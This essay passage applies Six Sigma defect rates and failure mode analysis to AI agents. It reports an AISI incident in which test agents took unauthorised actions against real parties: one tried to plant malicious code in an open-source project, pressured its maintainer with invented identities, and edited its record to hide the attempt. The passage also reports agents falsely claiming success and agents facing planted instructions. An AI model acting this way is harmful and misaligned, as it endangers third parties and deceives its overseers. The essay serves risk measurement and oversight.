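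Agents avoid both of Shenvi's problems to some extent. The same agent can take different actions on the same task, and a company can run it a thousand times and count the failures. Its failure rate is therefore a real probability, unlike the number of defects per line of code. Repeated runs make the plain defect rate more meaningful, but they still don't supply a tolerance for correctness.

Some properties of software do have a tolerance. In one of Shenvi's examples, a DVD recorder has at most 15 seconds to start playing a disc. An agent's response time and cost per task are similar, and a company could calculate a proper sigma level for either. But Shenvi says that going a second over the limit doesn't necessarily make a product defective.

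Another objection is that software work isn't repetitive enough. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Software Quality by Reusing Knowledge and Experience* points out that manufacturers often build quality models on large amounts of data from places where workers repeat the same function. Some manufacturing has the same problem as software. *Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing* (2026) finds that methods from mass production have limited use in 3D printing, where a machine may make a design only once. This suggests the important distinction is between repeated and one-off work, whether or not the product is physical. An agent that handles thousands of similar refunds is closer to a factory than one that writes a new market analysis each week.

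Defenders of Six Sigma in software mostly kept its method without its numerical target. Christine Tayntor, who wrote a book on the subject, agrees in a 2004 ADTmag interview, *Six Sigma to the rescue?*, that a software team is unlikely to reach a true six-sigma level. But she argues that a specific, measurable goal still makes improvement more likely, because the team has to know its current defect rate and plan how to reduce it. iSixSigma warns that people who map the hardware model directly onto software can become confused or miss the connection entirely.

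ADTmag's *Six Sigmas not for everyone* (2004), a guest column, is also more doubtful about the method. Finding the root cause of even one software defect takes a lot of research, and a proper analysis covers hundreds of defects. The cause might be an ambiguous request, an incomplete specification or a poor programmer. Agents have an advantage here because the trajectory records what the agent did and often why, though somebody still has to read it.

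Tayntor's position seems right for agents. A team can set a goal of "fewer than 100 wrong refunds per million" without assuming a bell curve. But her argument supports any clear target, and is no reason to choose 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Steps also differ greatly in importance. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" took 98 actions, but Wang, Wen and colleagues note that only two, renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent. The other 96 have almost no bearing on the harm, but they make the defect rate per step look better or worse depending on how an inspector scores the waiting.

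A more serious case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

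In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. AISI's account gives no total number of actions, so a rate per action requires an assumption about the length of the runs:

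| What counts as an opportunity | Defects | Opportunities | DPMO | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | 122 | about 82,000 | 2.9 |
| Action, if runs average 200 actions | 19 | 24,400 | about 780 | 4.7 |
| Action, if runs average 1,000 actions | 19 | 122,000 | about 156 | 5.1 |

With about 46,000 actions per run, the agents would have met the Six Sigma target while attacking strangers in one run out of twelve.

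A deployer needs the rate per run, because the deployer decides whether to start each run and deals with the results. At 8.2 percent, a company that started 50 such runs a day could expect unauthorised actions in about four of them. The rate per run can't be reliably estimated from the rate per action, even with the right run length, because the actions clustered. If the 19 actions had occurred independently, they would have affected about 18 runs instead of 10. AISI says they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The number 19 also depends on how AISI divided that activity into separate actions.

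The overall 8.2 percent combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). The remaining five models took none in 44 combined runs, which is too few to rule out a rate of 6 percent.

None of these rates would carry over directly to ordinary use. The tests had no misuse filters, and some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. The runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

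The number of actions matters to whoever designs the monitoring, since a monitor that wrongly flags one action in 1,000 would raise about 24 false alarms over 122 runs of 200 actions each.

### Weighing defects by their consequences

Arthur Schneiderman, a quality manager who trained Six Sigma teams, thought an unweighted defect count could mislead a company about its progress. In *When is Six Sigma not Six Sigma?*, he imagines a team that eliminates ten unimportant defects while creating five important ones. Its defect count falls by five even though its customers are worse off.

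He proposes giving each kind of defect a weight between zero and one, based on how much it matters to the customer, and applying the weights to both the defects and the opportunities. Suppose each task has 2 payments with a weight of 1, 8 database writes with a weight of 0.1, and 30 reads with a weight of 0.01. In 1,000 tasks, an agent makes 2 payment errors, 5 write errors and 30 read errors. A new version makes 10 fewer read errors and 5 more payment errors:

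| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, write and read errors | 2, 5 and 30 | 7, 5 and 20 |
| Unweighted DPMO | 925 | 800 |
| Weighted DPMO | about 900 | about 2,480 |

The unweighted rate improves by 14 percent, but the weighted rate nearly triples. The weights are debatable, and Schneiderman admits that they make the measure less simple. But an unweighted count in effect gives every defect the same weight, which few customers would accept.

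Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a fuller version of the same idea. A team lists the ways in which a product or process could fail, then considers the effects of each failure, how likely it is, and how likely it is to go undetected, as Quality Digest explains. In the traditional method, the team scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. For the agent in this example, with invented scores, the analysis might look like this:

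| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong account | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Overwrites the wrong customer record | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Misreads a web page | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

Misread pages are the most frequent failure, but wrong payments rank first because they do more harm and are harder to notice in time. The team can lower the number by making a failure rarer, less harmful or easier to detect, whereas DPMO falls only when the failure becomes rarer.

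Detection deserves a high weight for agents. The behaviour AISI reported began on 25 July, and its security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged traffic through the Tor anonymity network. AISI had no live monitoring designed for that evaluation. Agents' own reports can make detection harder. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps. Even with no obstacles added, they flagged 27.4 percent of runs because the agent claimed success on an unfinished task or an action it never took.

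Multiplying the scores has the well-known flaw that a rare, severe failure can rank below a frequent, minor one. For example, a failure with the maximum severity of 10, a frequency of 1 and a detection score of 5 gets only 50, which puts it below the misread web page. A 2019 handbook from US and German car industry groups therefore replaced the product with a table of priorities that puts severity first. Agent developers should probably do the same, so that severe failures that haven't happened yet aren't ranked too low.

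### FMEA in the HORIZON benchmark

HORIZON, a benchmark for long agent tasks, draws on that handbook. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude models working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They sorted failures into seven categories, using a distinction from FMEA between faults in a process and faults in a design. Process risks arise as the agent works:

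- it misses a change in its environment;
- it misunderstands the instructions;
- it makes a bad plan;
- it builds on earlier mistakes.

Design risks come from limits in how people built the agent:

- its memory is too limited;
- it forgets a constraint;
- it holds false assumptions about the task.

Distinguishing memory failures from planning failures is useful because the remedies differ. If an agent makes a bad plan because it forgot a constraint, more examples of good planning may not help, but a list of constraints kept outside the model's memory could. Because one failure can lead to another, a single run can fall into several categories. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, so a developer who sets error allowances from short tasks may give too little attention to the errors that matter most in long ones.

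A language model assigned the categories. On a test set of 40 trajectories, it agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, while the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.61. These labels are good enough to show which problems are common, but too imprecise to check a limit of a few errors per million.

The categories describe causes, so they can't stand in for severity scores. Two of HORIZON's examples of planning errors differ in severity. In one, an agent quotes a comment with few votes as the most popular answer on a website. In the other, an agent deletes a database backup before the data transfer has finished, so nobody can recover the data if the transfer fails. A company would have to score the severity of each failure for its own work.

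HORIZON also partly addresses the problem of agents that inflate the number of opportunities by taking extra steps. Its "intrinsic horizon" is the smallest number of useful actions that could complete a task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight. If a company sets its target per required action, an agent that takes 50 actions on this task still has only eight opportunities. However, an expert or a solver has to establish the minimum for every task, which is practical for routine work but much harder for open-ended research.

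### A different allowance for each kind of step

Suppose a company accepts 5,000 failures per million runs of a 40-step task. The simplest rule is to assume that any error makes the task fail and divide the failures equally among the steps, which allows 5,000 / 40 = 125 DPMO per step.

A graded rule takes account of what each step does. Two of the 40 steps make payments that nobody can reverse, 8 write to a database that keeps old versions, and 30 only read. Assume that the agent or its software catches and repairs 90 percent of errors in the writes and reads, and none in the payments:

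| Kind of step | Steps per task | Allowed DPMO | Errors per million tasks | Errors left after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible payment | 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversible write | 8 | 2,375 | 19,000 | 1,900 |
| Read | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Whole task | 40 | | 49,100 | 5,000 |

Both rules give 5,000 failures per million tasks, or about 4,988 if you multiply the success rates instead. But the graded rule is more than twice as strict about payments and much more lenient about everything else. Averaged over all 40 steps, it allows about 1,230 DPMO, almost ten times the flat allowance.

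The target allows a higher error rate for writes than for reads because there are fewer writes. Halving the read error rate would prevent 1,500 failures per million tasks, while halving the write error rate would prevent 950. A company could divide the total allowance differently if one kind of error were cheaper to reduce.

The two totals match only because the flat rule doesn't account for repair. An agent that met the flat rule exactly and also repaired 90 percent of its write and read errors would fail 725 tasks per million, compared with 5,000 under the graded rule. But 250 of those 725 failures would be wrong payments, compared with 100 under the graded rule. Suppose a wrong payment costs $2,000, an unrepaired write error $100 and an unrepaired read error $20. Errors in a million tasks would then cost about $517,500 under the flat rule and $450,000 under the graded one. The company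 would lose less money under the graded rule despite almost seven times as many failed tasks, and it wouldn't need to get its reads down to 125 DPMO.

The graded rule depends heavily on the repair rate. At 80 percent instead of 90, failures rise to 9,900 per million, and with no repair they reach 49,100. Wang, Wen and colleagues found no complete repair in their sample of failed runs, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming 90 percent. A company can rely less on this assumption by setting its allowances for errors that remain after repair, at 50 DPMO for payments, about 240 for writes and 100 for reads. It can then check the finished work directly against those allowances.

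Keeping payment defects within 50 DPMO is hard when tools are unreliable. In one of Lia and Dipta's tests, a required write returns an error that doesn't show whether the write went through. An agent that retries without checking may perform the write twice. Among the weaker models, this obstacle alone caused failures on 34 percent of the tasks they had previously passed. If one payment in 1,000 produced such an error, and an agent mishandled a third of them, its defect rate would be about 330 DPMO, more than six times the limit.

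A payment's reference number protects against this only if it stays the same. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request each time, so a number derived from the wording may change. The surrounding software should therefore assign the number once and reuse it.

An allowance also applies only under conditions like those in which the company measured it. Lia and Dipta combined the ambiguous write error with three other obstacles: a request from someone who had no authority to change the task, a planted instruction, and a prompt to change something in an app outside the task. The average success rate fell from 69.5 to 31.3 percent, and the rate for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 96.6 to 56.0 percent. A company that sets its allowances on a clean test system could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in ordinary use.

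### When 3.4 is too strict or too lax

The allowed rate per step falls as tasks get longer, and it should also fall as failures get more expensive. Suppose a company will accept an average loss of L per task from errors, each unrepaired error costs C, and the task has n steps. The allowed rate is then

q = L ÷ (n × C)

With an accepted loss of 10 cents per task, this gives the following allowances in DPMO:

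| Cost of an error | 5 steps | 40 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1,000 | 125 | 5 |
| $1,000 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| $100,000 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

The Six Sigma figure of 3.4 DPMO is about right in only two of the nine cases: a 40-step task with $1,000 errors and a 1,000-step task with $20 errors. For a short task with cheap errors, it is about 300 times stricter than necessary. An agent that gathers background reading for an employee does this kind of task, so money spent on getting it to 3.4 DPMO would mostly be wasted. For a 1,000-step task with $100,000 errors, the figure is 3,400 times too lax.

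Schneiderman thought that only routine, mature processes with very high volume should consider six sigma as a goal, and he guessed that three sigma might be closer to right for many important processes. His advice makes sense for whole tasks, where three sigma means a success rate of about 93 percent. But if each step of a 40-step task succeeded at that rate, only about 6 percent of runs would be free of errors. A company that adopts a sigma target therefore has to say whether it applies to steps or to whole tasks.

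Schneiderman also warned that a fixed target discourages redesign, because major changes usually worsen performance before improving it. An agent team that has tuned its prompts and checks to one model may make more errors in the first weeks after switching to a better one. If its pay depends on its DPMO, it will be tempted not to switch. He suggested relaxing the target temporarily during a justified redesign. He had also heard of companies that dropped a persistent defect from the count because the team didn't control its cause. An agent team might do the same with crashes caused by its model provider, even though the customer's task still failed.

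Average loss is the wrong measure for errors that could ruin a company, because the company may not survive long enough for the average to matter. The company also couldn't verify a rate as low as 0.025 DPMO, since that would take about 120 million steps without an error. In such cases it is better to limit what the agent can do. After its incident, AISI decided to add detailed network controls to these tests and to require a justification for any internet access, instead of granting it by default.

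Limits of this kind can also loosen a target enough to make it achievable. If the bank refuses any payment over $1,000 without a person's approval, the worst wrong payment costs $1,000 instead of $100,000. The allowed defect rate for a 40-step task then rises from 0.025 to 2.5 DPMO, even though the agent is no more accurate.
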